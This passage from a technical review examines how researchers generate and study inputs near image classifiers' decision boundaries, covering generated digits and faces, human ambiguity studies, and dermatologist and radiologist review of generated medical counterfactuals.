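Gomes and colleagues trained fifteen small two-class networks, three for each of five pairs of similar digits or clothes. For each network they trained a GASTeN generator, produced 15,000 images, and kept those to which the network assigned a probability within 0.1 of one half. This filter removed 86% of the images on average, leaving about 2,100 per network, and raised the FID by an average of 250 points. In the one case where Teixeira and colleagues could compute the same figure for GASTeN, the rise was 3.4 points. Some of Gomes and colleagues' filtered sets were probably too small for a reliable FID, but a rise of 250 suggests that many of the remaining images were noise.

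Gomes and colleagues then group the remaining images. They shorten each image's embedding to between 10 and 60 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and assign each image to one of 3 to 15 clusters. The prototype of each cluster is its medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike an average, the medoid is an image that the generator produced.

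They judged the clusters by the silhouette score. If $a$ is an image's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means compact, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. The fifteen sets scored between 0.26 and 0.52. These scores are biased upward, because Gomes and colleagues chose the UMAP and mixture model settings that maximised them. The chosen number of clusters tended to be either small or large, such as 3 or 15, with no clear pattern. The near-half images may not fall into a natural number of groups.

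The best-scoring set came from a network that separates 7s from 1s. Its prototypes differed in slant, but all lacked part of the upper stroke of the 7. To see whether this mattered, Gomes and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which assigns each pixel a share of the difference between the classifier's output for an image and its output for reference images. The elbow at the top and the middle line of the 7 counted towards "7", and pixels in the centre of the image counted towards "1". They conclude that the network has difficulty learning the upper stroke.

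The maps support a weaker claim, that the network uses the upper stroke to tell a 7 from a 1. People do the same, and a 7 without that stroke is hard to tell from a 1, so this part of the boundary may be sensible. The missing stroke could also come from the generator, which made all the images. To test this, one could gradually erase the upper stroke from real 7s and, for comparison, erase the same number of dark pixels elsewhere. If only erasing the stroke lowers the probability of a 7 to one half, the network depends on the stroke regardless of the generator.

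Pixel attribution also depends on the reference, which can change whether a feature counts for or against the label. In the film-review classifier, a review with two positive words and one negative word has a logit of 0.1, the same as an empty review. With the empty review as the reference, the positive words contribute +5 and the negative word −5. With Review A as the reference, which has four positive words, the positive words contribute −5 because there are two fewer of them, and the negative word contributes another −5.

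*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) argues that the reference should lie on the decision boundary, so that it favours no class. The pixel contributions for a near-half image then add up to roughly zero, and the map shows which pixels offset each other.

### Boundary complexity and performance on new data

In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guan and Loew (2020) used boundary samples to try to predict, without a test set, which of several networks would do best on new data. They hypothesised that if two networks fit the same training data almost perfectly, the one with the simpler boundary will generalise better.

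They collect boundary points on lines between training examples of opposite classes and apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. The complexity score is the entropy of the shares $q_i = \lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \log q_i$$

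The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in all $n$ directions. A smooth circle and a jagged one would both score about 1, so Guan and Loew work with small patches of the boundary. They connect one training example to an example of the other class and to that example's nearest neighbours, score the resulting boundary points, and repeat this thousands of times.

| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Average score |
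|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | three small hidden layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.087 |
| Breast tumours | one wide hidden layer | 92.1% | 0.113 |
| Cat and dog photographs | three convolutional layers | 73.0% | 0.850 |
| Cat and dog photographs | one convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.877 |
| Cat and dog photographs | no convolutional layers | 58.3% | 0.887 |

In both datasets, the networks with lower scores were more accurate. For the photographs, this order held for all six numbers of neighbours that Guan and Loew tried. They report p-values near zero, but these concern only whether the scores differ between particular networks. The evidence that the score predicts accuracy comes from five networks, and a score unrelated to accuracy would rank the networks correctly in both datasets one time in twelve.

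The score also measures how many directions the points spread over, not how much the boundary bends. The tumour data have 30 features, so a flat boundary has 29 dimensions, and points spread evenly over it would score $\log 29/\log 30$, or about 0.99. Guan and Loew acknowledge that a low score does not guarantee a simple boundary, and that scores are comparable only between networks trained on the same data.

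Later work gives the hypothesis partial support at best. Burfitt and colleagues estimated the amount of boundary in a region by sampling random points and counting how many lay within a small distance of the boundary. They varied the dropout rate in convolutional networks and found the least boundary around the training images at or just below the rate with the best test accuracy. But around points found by bisecting between classes, the amount of boundary generally rose with dropout, even where accuracy was rising too. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the amount of boundary fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another.

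Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves more at the points closest to an image than at points between two test images. Training on adversarial examples flattened it in both places, and the training method affected curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. This complicates the idea that a simpler boundary is better, because *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarial training sharply lowered test accuracy.

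*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) reports that, in the embedding of a fully trained network, the boundary between cats and dogs is almost straight, and that complicated structures appear late in training and then vanish. The linear last layer makes the boundary flat in the embedding anyway, so this is little evidence of its shape among images. Snapshots from shortly before the end of training, when some cats and dogs still overlap, are more useful because they indicate which classes the finished network will confuse.

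Lei and colleagues measure how far the boundary moves when they retrain the network. They trained each kind of network ten times with different random seeds and calculated how often two copies disagreed on 100,000 GAN images. Networks whose copies disagreed less tended to have higher test accuracy, across three architectures and three ways of training. This is partly because at least one copy must be wrong whenever two disagree, so on any labelled data their average error rate must be at least half their rate of disagreement. The measure is still practical because it needs no labels.

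### How much of the boundary a sample covers

These studies conflict partly because they sample different parts of a very large surface. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the input, so for a 28 by 28 image it has 783 dimensions. Burfitt and colleagues point out that a grid with 100 points per axis needs 10,000 points in two dimensions and $100^n$ in $n$ dimensions. Even with two points per axis, covering the MNIST boundary would require $2^{783}$ points, a 236-digit number.

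A sparse sample can still give good averages, because the error of a random estimate depends on the number of samples, not on the dimension. If 1,050 of 2,100 images scored near one half lack an upper stroke, the standard error of that share is about one percentage point. A feature absent from all 2,100 could still occur in up to about 0.14% of such images, at 95% confidence. Both calculations assume independent samples, but successive steps of an MCMC chain are not independent. The figures also describe only the images that one generator makes and one filter keeps, not the boundary as a whole.

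If the latent code has five numbers, the boundary has only four dimensions, and 10,000 points would cover it at ten per axis. The search can cover the boundary well within the generator's range, but the result still depends on the generator. Teixeira and colleagues' new layers nearly tripled the number of near-half images for one unchanged classifier, so the yield of a search is a poor measure of how uncertain a classifier is.

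Weißl and colleagues report how many of the possible classes their boundary tests reach, so readers can at least see when some are missed. They note that full coverage is often impossible because some classes lie too far apart.

### When a search finds nothing

Bayes-TrEx found no ambiguous images between 0 and 7, while DeepDIG produced borderline samples for all 45 pairs of digits. The classifiers were different, and DeepDIG accepts ties in which both classes score below one half, but the contrast shows that an empty result doesn't prove that two classes share no boundary. The classifier may change its answer so abruptly that almost no inputs score near one half, either because the classes are distinct or because the model is overconfident. Alternatively, the sampler may be too weak to find ambiguous inputs that do exist.

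A useful first control is to generate one clear image of each class and bisect between their latent codes. If every path between them crosses a third class, the two classes may not meet anywhere in the generator's range. If they do meet, one can measure how much of the path scores between 0.4 and 0.6. This band takes up 5.4% of the line from Review A to Review B, but only 0.54% when all the weights and the bias are multiplied by ten. Of a hundred random points on the line, about five would land in the first band, but there is a 58% chance that none would land in the second. So if a search missed the band, a wide band suggests that the sampler is weak, while a narrow one suggests that the classifier is steep.

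Another control is to divide all the logits by ten and run the same search again. The boundary stays where it was, but in a two-class model every input that used to score between 0.017 and 0.983 now scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If a search that failed before now succeeds, it failed because the original band was too narrow. This is a fairer test of a sampler than Booth and colleagues' always-ambiguous classifier, because the sampler still has to find the original boundary.

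Real labelled data can then show whether a sharp boundary is justified or the classifier is overconfident. If the classifier is right about 98% of the time on new cases to which it gives a probability of 0.98, the sharpness is justified there. If it is right only 80% of the time on those cases, it is overconfident.

Positive findings need controls too. If the 7s found with a different generator have complete upper strokes, the first generator caused the gap. If the gap disappears after retraining the classifier with a new random seed, it was specific to that network rather than a sign of a general difficulty in separating 7s from 1s.

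## Whether people find the same inputs ambiguous

Lang and Baum's handwriting learner failed in 1992 because people could not reliably label the images it generated. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical question as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and reports that people's answers were very inconsistent.

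Two years earlier, Baum and Lang had shown in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* that the method worked well when a computer program gave the answers. The learner repeatedly bisects the line between two examples with different labels to find the true boundary, so it needs a new label at every step. In the simple networks they studied, each boundary point found this way lies on a flat surface that belongs to one hidden unit. With $n$ input features, $n$ points on that surface determine the unit's weights. For a target network with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, the method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while ordinary training was stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data after 150 hours. In *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*, Baum (1991) expected human experts to be able to answer such questions for most problems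 of interest.

Bisection works badly when the labeller is unsure, because it quickly reaches the images that are hardest to label and never rechecks an answer. Suppose the true change lies 30% of the way along the line and the person labels the first image, at 50%, wrongly. The search then keeps the wrong half and converges on the 50% mark, even if every later answer is correct. If people are reliable except in some stretch around the boundary, the search always ends somewhere in that stretch.

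This would do little harm only if the stretch were much shorter than the distance between points. That distance is small, because Baum and Lang found the other points on each surface by moving slightly from the first one and searching again. If the error in each point is as large as the distance between the points, the tilt of the fitted surface is meaningless. People would also have to answer a burdensome number of questions. A 28 by 28 image would need 784 points per hidden unit, or 7,840 questions at ten questions per point.

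### Learning from unreliable answers

Angluin and colleagues responded with a theory of learning from labellers who sometimes say "I don't know" or give a wrong label without warning. In their model, an adversary chooses the affected inputs, and asking again gives the same answer. Asking several people and taking the majority reduces errors if those errors are independent. With an error rate of 20%, the majority of five answers is wrong about 6% of the time. A majority doesn't help with a blurred image that splits people evenly, or with an image that most people misread in the same way.

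In this theory, the learner can also propose a complete rule and find out either that it is right or that it fails on a particular input. Angluin and colleagues proved that a learner who can ask both kinds of question can still find several kinds of rule efficiently, including decision trees, although the time it needs grows with the number of bad answers. For "I don't know" answers, they consider a lenient standard under which the final rule may classify those inputs either way. If a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it hardly matters what the classifier calls it. They mention a stricter model by Frazier and colleagues (1994), in which the learner must also learn which inputs get an "I don't know" from the labeller, which would suit someone who wants to know where people are unsure.

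In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) assume that only questions near the boundary, where Lang and Baum encountered bad answers, may get a wrong or "don't care" answer. They also assume that ordinary examples never come from that region. They then show how to learn a class bounded by two flat surfaces. The assumption about examples is roughly right for handwritten digits but wrong for facial expressions. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports that people disagreed on 72% of the test images in FER+, a set of face photographs with up to ten labels each.

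### Marking the change in a row of images

In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) show people a row of generated images that turns from one class into another, such as from a 0 into an 8, and ask them to mark where the class changes. This is easier than naming a blurry image on its own.

Their classifier is linear and works on the latent codes of a GAN that also has an encoder, so its current boundary is the flat surface $w\cdot z + b = 0$. The learner picks an image by any of the usual rules, such as uncertainty sampling. If the code of that image is $z^*$, the nearest point on the current boundary is

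$$z^p = z^* - \frac{w\cdot z^* + b}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

and the query line runs through both points:

$$q(t) = z^p + (z^* - z^p)\,t$$

The line is perpendicular to the current boundary, which makes a clear change of class more likely. All lines for the same classifier are therefore parallel, and the choice of image only shifts the line sideways. The learner cuts the line off at the smallest sphere that contains the codes of all the data, and the generator turns evenly spaced points on the line into images.

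The classifier's own change of class is at $z^p$, so the distance from there to the person's mark is the classifier's error along that line. The person also labels the chosen image. The learner then minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{class}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{regress}} + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises labelled images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $L_{\text{regress}}$ is the average of $(w\cdot z+b)^2$ over the marked points. The marks alone would not be enough, because setting $w$ and $b$ to zero satisfies them perfectly.

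Ten people each marked the same ten rows for three tasks: telling 0 from 8 in MNIST, doing the same in photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and telling shoes from handbags. Huijser and van Gemert then tested how much error the method tolerates by replacing the person with an SVM trained on all the labels and shifting its marks at random. The last column gives the largest standard deviation of these shifts at which marking boundaries still scored higher than labelling single images.

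| Task | Rows in which people saw no change | Average deviation between people's marks | Largest tolerable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 of 10 | 4 images | 3 images |
| SVHN | 1 of 10 | 1 image | 3 images |
| Shoes and handbags | 5 of 10 | 9 images | 4 images |

The variation in people's marks was well within what the method can handle on SVHN, but on MNIST it was large enough to cancel most or all of the gain, though Huijser and van Gemert consider it well within the method's limits on both digit tasks. For shoes and handbags the variation was far too large, which they blame on the quality of the generated images.

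They score each method by the area under its learning curve over 150 questions. Dividing this area by 150 gives the average test accuracy during training. The next table uses error-free answers from the SVM. Each cell gives the accuracy from ordinary labelling, then the accuracy from marking boundaries.

| How the learner picks images | MNIST | SVHN | Shoes and handbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain | 96.0%, 97.2% | 79.1%, 82.9% | 95.5%, 96.9% |
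| Uncertain and typical of the data | 90.4%, 94.7% | 66.4%, 77.9% | 74.7%, 90.1% |
| Centres of five clusters | 94.5%, 96.7% | 65.3%, 70.9% | 87.3%, 95.8% |
| At random | 94.8%, 96.7% | 77.5%, 83.1% | 93.7%, 96.7% |

Marking boundaries did better in every comparison. With uncertainty sampling, the gain over all pairs of digits was 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and about 2 on SVHN. Marking boundaries also made uncertainty sampling almost unnecessary, since random images did about as well.

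The gains were smaller when a person answered. Over the first ten questions, average accuracy rose from 85% to 88% on MNIST, from 57% to 58% on SVHN and from 81% to 82% on shoes and handbags. Only the MNIST gain was statistically significant. The comparison also doesn't account for the effort each question takes. A boundary question yields both a label and a marked point, but the person has to look through a whole row of images to answer it. Huijser and van Gemert acknowledge that the method may not save time, which matters if the labeller is an expert paid by the hour, such as a radiologist.

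### Digits on a classifier's boundary

The rows show that people can often locate a change when they see both sides of it, but not whether a single image that a classifier scores near one half also divides people. Wei and colleagues tested this with their generated digits. Of 400 participants, they excluded 154 who had misread too many clear digits. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or about six per image. They could choose any digit from 0 to 9 and had no time limit.

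Only 9,975 of these images score near one half, meaning that a classifier gave each of its top two digits a probability above 0.4. Wei and colleagues generated them with uncertainty guidance, using five classifiers in turn. They generated the other 9,968 with controversial guidance, which required two classifiers to assign probabilities above 0.9 to different digits. Both kinds of image also had to pass the filter for looking like a digit.

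They sorted the images by how people answered:

| Outcome | Share of answers for the two target digits together | Share for the less popular target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 80% | at least 10% |
| Bias | at least 80% | below 10% |
| Failure | below 80% | any |

With six answers per image, an image can count as a success without being very ambiguous, since five votes for 7 and one for 3 are enough. If each viewer of a clear 7 had a 5% chance of pressing 3 by mistake, 26% of such images would count as successes. Six answers can also miss real ambiguity. If a fifth of all viewers would see a 3, there is a 26% chance that none of the six people asked would see one.

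Success and bias together accounted for nearly 80% of the images. In the remaining fifth or so, more than 20% of the answers named some other digit. People largely agreed on about half of the images. The success rate was above 35% for the pairs 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. In the ImageNet experiment, photographs were easier to make ambiguous than digits, and frogs and turtles were among the most successful pairs.

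Images that two classifiers confidently labelled as different digits (controversial guidance) divided people more often than images that a single classifier scored near one half (uncertainty guidance). This may be because a controversial image has to contain strong evidence for both digits, while a score near one half can also come from weak evidence for either, as with the film review that contains no opinion words.

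Results also varied by classifier. For near-half images, CORNet, a network modelled on the visual system, gave the best results, and logistic regression, the least accurate of the five classifiers, gave the worst. For controversial images, people chose the digit that CORNet had been pushed towards almost 60% of the time, compared with about 20% for logistic regression.

For VGG, one of the five networks, output entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the entropy of people's answers. Image selection probably lowered this figure, because the set includes about 4,000 controversial images that were meant to divide people but that VGG had to be nearly certain about. After Wei and colleagues fine-tuned VGG on a mixture of ordinary digits and people's answers, the correlation on held-out images rose to 0.74. Much of the pattern in human disagreement can therefore be predicted from the image,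 but VGG had not learned it from ordinary training with one label per digit.

Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Fine-tuning a network further on one person's answers made it about five percentage points better at predicting that person's answers, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. Wei and colleagues also generated images meant to make two particular people disagree. In a test with 18 people, the share of images that split a pair was only about 3 percentage points higher than in the original set. But when a pair did split, each person gave the predicted answer about 12 points more often. An image can therefore divide people even when each finds it clear. Hesitation also played a part, since people tended to take longer over the images that divided them.

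### Facial expressions

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with generated faces. They kept the data of 66 of 100 participants, who gave 22,450 answers about 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. Participants saw each face for a fifth of a second, then chose one of six emotions. An image counted as a success if each of the two target emotions received more than 25% of the answers and the two combined received more than 60%. Nearly 80% of the images were successes or biased towards one target. For one network, fine-tuning raised the correlation between model and human entropy from 0.26 to 0.85.

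Deng and colleagues conclude that faces on a network's boundary also divide people, but their method does not ensure that the faces are on the boundary. Their loss multiplies the network's probabilities by the target probabilities and reverses the sign. With a target of one half for each of two emotions, the sum is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(p_a + p_b)$$

This has the same value for an even split as for complete certainty about one of the two emotions, so it does not push towards a tie, unlike the cross-entropy in Wei and colleagues' digit experiment. The filter doesn't require a tie either. It accepts a face if the network's score for each target emotion is higher than for three quarters of ordinary faces, which could still be a low score if the emotion is rare.

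It is also unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the search. People often disagree about ordinary faces, as the FER+ labels show, and any face is harder to read when seen for only a fifth of a second. Showing the same participants unselected faces for the same length of time would help separate these effects.

### Where people and classifiers switch

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, compared whole transitions between two classes. They gave a diffusion model a weighted average of the text codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with a share $\alpha$ of rabbit between 0.3 and 0.7, and generated 300 images. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit". For eight ImageNet classifiers, Hu and colleagues added up the probabilities of the duck classes and of the rabbit classes and rescaled the two sums to total one.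 They then fitted the same curve to people and classifiers,

$$P(\text{rabbit}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-m)}}$$

where $m$ is the mixture at which the two answers are equally likely and $\beta$ is the steepness of the change.

The classifiers switched to "rabbit" at a lower share of rabbit than people did, and most of them switched more sharply. In a second series, from elephants to rabbits, the difference between where the classifiers and people switched was similar but smaller. AlexNet, the oldest network, was an exception in some respects.

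As an invented example, suppose people switch at $m = 0.5$ with a steepness of 15, and a classifier switches at $m = 0.4$ with a steepness of 30. The classifier scores between 0.4 and 0.6 for mixtures from about 0.39 to 0.41, while people are that evenly divided only from about 0.47 to 0.53, so the two ranges do not overlap. A search for inputs that the classifier scores at one half would find a real in-between animal at $m = 0.4$, but 82% of people would call it a duck.

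Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the shift comes from how the classifiers learned or from peculiarities of the generated images. Because of the rescaling, a classifier can also appear evenly split between duck and rabbit while giving most of its probability to a third animal.

### How often ambiguity is shared

An input can be ambiguous to people only, to models only, or to both. Singh and Pakrashi measured how often each happens using CIFAR-10H, the CIFAR-10 test set with about 51 human labels per image. They fine-tuned eight networks and called an image divided if the networks did not all predict the same class, or if the people who labelled it did not all agree.

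| Who is divided | FER+ faces | CIFAR-10H photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| Models only | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| People only | 33.5% | 50.4% |
| Both | 38.5% | 13.9% |

Images that are ambiguous only to people appear very common, but the figure for photographs depends heavily on how many people were asked. Fifty-one people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight networks. If each person had a 2% chance of pressing the wrong button on each image, 64% of the images would count as divided even if none were ambiguous, which matches the observed total. Such slips can't explain all of the disagreement, because dissenting votes tended to go to similar animals, such as horse for deer or dog for cat. Still, 50.4% is better read as an upper limit on the share of photographs that are seriously ambiguous to people but not to these networks. Slips inflate the figure for faces less,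 because each image had at most ten labels.

The same table suggests that model disagreement is a fairly good warning sign of human disagreement. When the networks disagreed, people did too in 88% of cases for faces and 84% for photographs, compared with about 60% in both sets when the networks agreed. But model disagreement misses many of the images that divided people. The networks disagreed on 54% of those faces and only 22% of those photographs.

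Disagreement among eight networks is a different measure from how close one network's score is to one half. Singh and Pakrashi also compared the networks' confidence and entropy with human disagreement and found rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.55. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation, but training on the spread of human answers improved the correlation, as it did for the generated digits and faces.

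Inputs that are ambiguous only to models are rare among ordinary images, but searching directly over pixels can produce any number of them. Using generative models makes them less common but does not eliminate them, and many of the near-half digits in Wei and colleagues' set were biased towards one target.

A search for scores near one half cannot return inputs that people find ambiguous but the classifier classifies confidently. Identifying them requires several human labels per input, including for inputs that the classifier scores far from one half.

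## Expert review of generated boundary cases

Expert review provides information that an accuracy figure doesn't. Lay raters can show that people disagree about a generated image, but they usually can't say whether the disagreement is warranted. A specialist can name the feature that puts the image near the boundary and judge whether that feature should matter. They can also reject a medical image that couldn't come from a real patient, or notice that the category itself is badly defined.

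Badly defined categories are an easily overlooked cause of scores near one half. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained a classifier to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs. They counted mild cases as normal and moderate ones as diseased. A photograph of an eye between the two grades could well score near one half, and an ophthalmologist would see that the cause may be the cutoff between the grades rather than a defect in the classifier.

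### Skin lesions on both sides of the threshold

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked dermatologists to review generated images for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. (A journal published the work later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.) DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier. ModelDerm is an academic classifier from 2018, and a later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are phone apps. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

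For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one GAN on ordinary clinical photographs and another on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Each GAN alters an image so that the classifier's output falls in a chosen tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The GANs are also trained to keep the altered image realistic and to be able to recover the original from it. The researchers used them to make two versions of each image, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant.

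The researchers discarded pairs whose two images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold, and images in which either of two dermatologists saw artefacts. They kept only photographs that passed both checks for all five classifiers, which left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

Two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs separately and in random order, without knowing which version was which. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed what differed and in which direction. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs, and DeGrave and colleagues grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, with room for new entries.

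Each pair of images crosses the decision boundary and shows what changes the classifier's score, but neither image has to score between 0.4 and 0.6 or look ambiguous. The same GANs could generate images that score near one half, because two of their ten target ranges are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, but the dermatologists annotated only the pairs.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
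|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | yes, towards melanoma |
| Irregular pigment network | towards melanoma in three classifiers, on dermoscopic images | yes |
| More colours in the lesion | usually towards melanoma | yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | towards melanoma, mainly in SIIM-ISIC | yes, a specific sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | towards melanoma in clinical photographs | no established use |
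| Pinker surrounding skin | direction depends on the classifier | no established use |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | direction depends on the classifier | not in guidelines, though they may reflect sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | usually towards benign in dermoscopic images | no established use |

The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most of the pairs, more often than any other difference. That is reassuring, but the second most common difference in clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin, is a concern. It appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. It is unclear from the pairs whether the cause is skin tone or lighting, because the GAN may change both together. Either could make the classifier less reliable for patients with dark skin.

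DeGrave and colleagues tested one of the unsound features directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's output and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the pairs. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, enough to take an image from 0.58 to 0.41.

Scanoma labelled one benign lesion malignant because of its dark pigment and irregular network, and the dermatologists among the authors would have ordered a biopsy. It labelled another benign lesion malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked visible grooves. A test score counts each as one false positive, but only the second points to a fault that a developer should fix.

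The dermatologists could miss a subtle change that moves the score a lot, so how often they noted a feature is only a rough guide to its influence. A classifier can also appear to use sound features and still be inaccurate. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers made better predictions. All five classifiers did poorly on a third collection of photographs, which none had been trained on.

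### Google's expert panel

Dermatologists may recognise a medically irrelevant feature without knowing how it got into the data. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) therefore added social scientists and engineers to the review. They studied eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the eye or retina.

Lang and colleagues' generator, StylEx, is a StyleGAN trained to rebuild an image without changing the classifier's output. It has 5,952 style settings, each of which changes one aspect of the image. They dropped the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations. They kept a setting if it shifted the classifier's probability by more than 0.15 in roughly a tenth of the images of both classes, or a fifth of one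 class. About ten settings per classifier remained. A shift of 0.15 may not bring an image to the boundary, so this method also identifies what changes a score but does not produce cases near one half.

For each setting, the panel saw five animated images in which the feature grew and shrank. A clinician described the change first, and then the social scientists added their notes. Everyone read all the notes and searched the literature before the panel met. The panel could reach one of four verdicts (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024): a known association, one that appears in the literature but needs statistical checking, a new one worth studying, or a probable product of confounding or bias.

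Some features were familiar, such as the spoke-like opacities of a cataract, but others were not medical. For example, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The clinician pointed out that women wear more eye makeup and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the classifier was probably using makeup as a proxy for sex. Other members noticed that the change affected only black eyeliner and asked whether it would appear among patients with darker skin.

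The apparent discoveries need more caution. Paler eyelid margins raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, and the panel suggested a link through the eyelid's oil glands, which diabetes can affect. But that classifier ranked a random patient with high blood sugar above one without it only 70% of the time, well below the roughly 80% that Lang and colleagues had set as their standard. For some other features, the experts could see the change but could not describe or explain it.

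### Readers who see a graded series

A pair of images shows only the start and end of a change. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists watched short looping videos in which the feature behind a positive prediction faded as the classifier's score fell. They reviewed 240 predictions, half of them wrong, once with the video and once with conventional maps of influential pixels. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

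The video raised the readers' confidence in correct predictions by only 0.15 points on average. For wrong predictions the change was 0.04, which could be chance, so the readers did not clearly become better at rejecting errors. The videos still gave clues to what the classifier relied on. In some cases an implanted port shrank as the score for "mass" fell, so the classifier had mistaken the port for a mass. One radiologist suspected that the classifier detected collapsed lungs by the chest tube, which treats the condition and would be missing in new patients.

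In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to alter small tiles of tissue images in steps until most of them changed class. Pathologists saw four or five images per series and ticked the features present in the first and the last. When the label changed from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung to adenocarcinoma, gland-like structures appeared and signs of keratin faded, consistent with textbook descriptions. However, some tiles kept squamous features that are unusual in adenocarcinoma, which suggests that the classifier gives those features little weight.

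The pathologists knew which image was the original and chose from a ready-made list, so their expectations could have influenced their choices. Žigutytė and colleagues also altered real tiles that already scored close to the threshold for a genetic defect in bowel tumours, and these often needed smaller changes to switch class. These tiles are the closest examples in this work to inputs scored near one half, but the pathologists' survey on that task used the tiles that contributed most to each prediction.

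Ilanchezian and colleagues tested whether specialists could read generated images as well as real ones. In sets of three retinal photographs, ophthalmologists and AI researchers picked out the generated one 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Five ophthalmologists then graded 81% of real images and 78% of generated ones correctly. With only 200 answers, the margin of error for generated images extends down to about 64%. The grading test also used only generated images that more than five people in the first experiment had mistaken for real, so the result applies to the generator's most realistic images. Generated cross-sectional scans of the retina were easier to spot.

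None of these studies had specialists diagnose images deliberately generated to score near one half. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) mainly evaluates whether the classifier's prediction changes and how similar the image stays to the original.

### Sending uncertain real cases to an expert

Hospitals can also use uncertain scores to decide which real cases a doctor should read. The doctor then has to diagnose the patient, and may learn nothing about why the classifier gave that score. Experts who review generated images are instead examining the classifier, ideally before anyone relies on it.

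Screening programmes have a strong reason to try such routing. In Germany two radiologists read every mammogram, and most show no cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulates four ways of dividing the work in liver cancer screening. The best cut the radiologists' workload by 54.5%, with better specificity and no meaningful loss of sensitivity. But it selected cases for radiologists, including some that a model had cleared, based on the models' answers rather than the uncertainty of their scores. The same paper cites a mammography study by Lauritzen and colleagues that comes closer to using a middle band, since it required two readers for moderate-risk cases.

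Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer can catch only the errors that have uncertain scores. By the figures given earlier, Na's guard model abstained on the least confident half of cases, which contained about 84% of its errors. That is useful, but someone has to review half of all cases. Reviewing only a narrow band of scores can catch far fewer errors. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's digit networks made most of their mistakes with high scores, so a reviewer who saw only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would have missed most of them.

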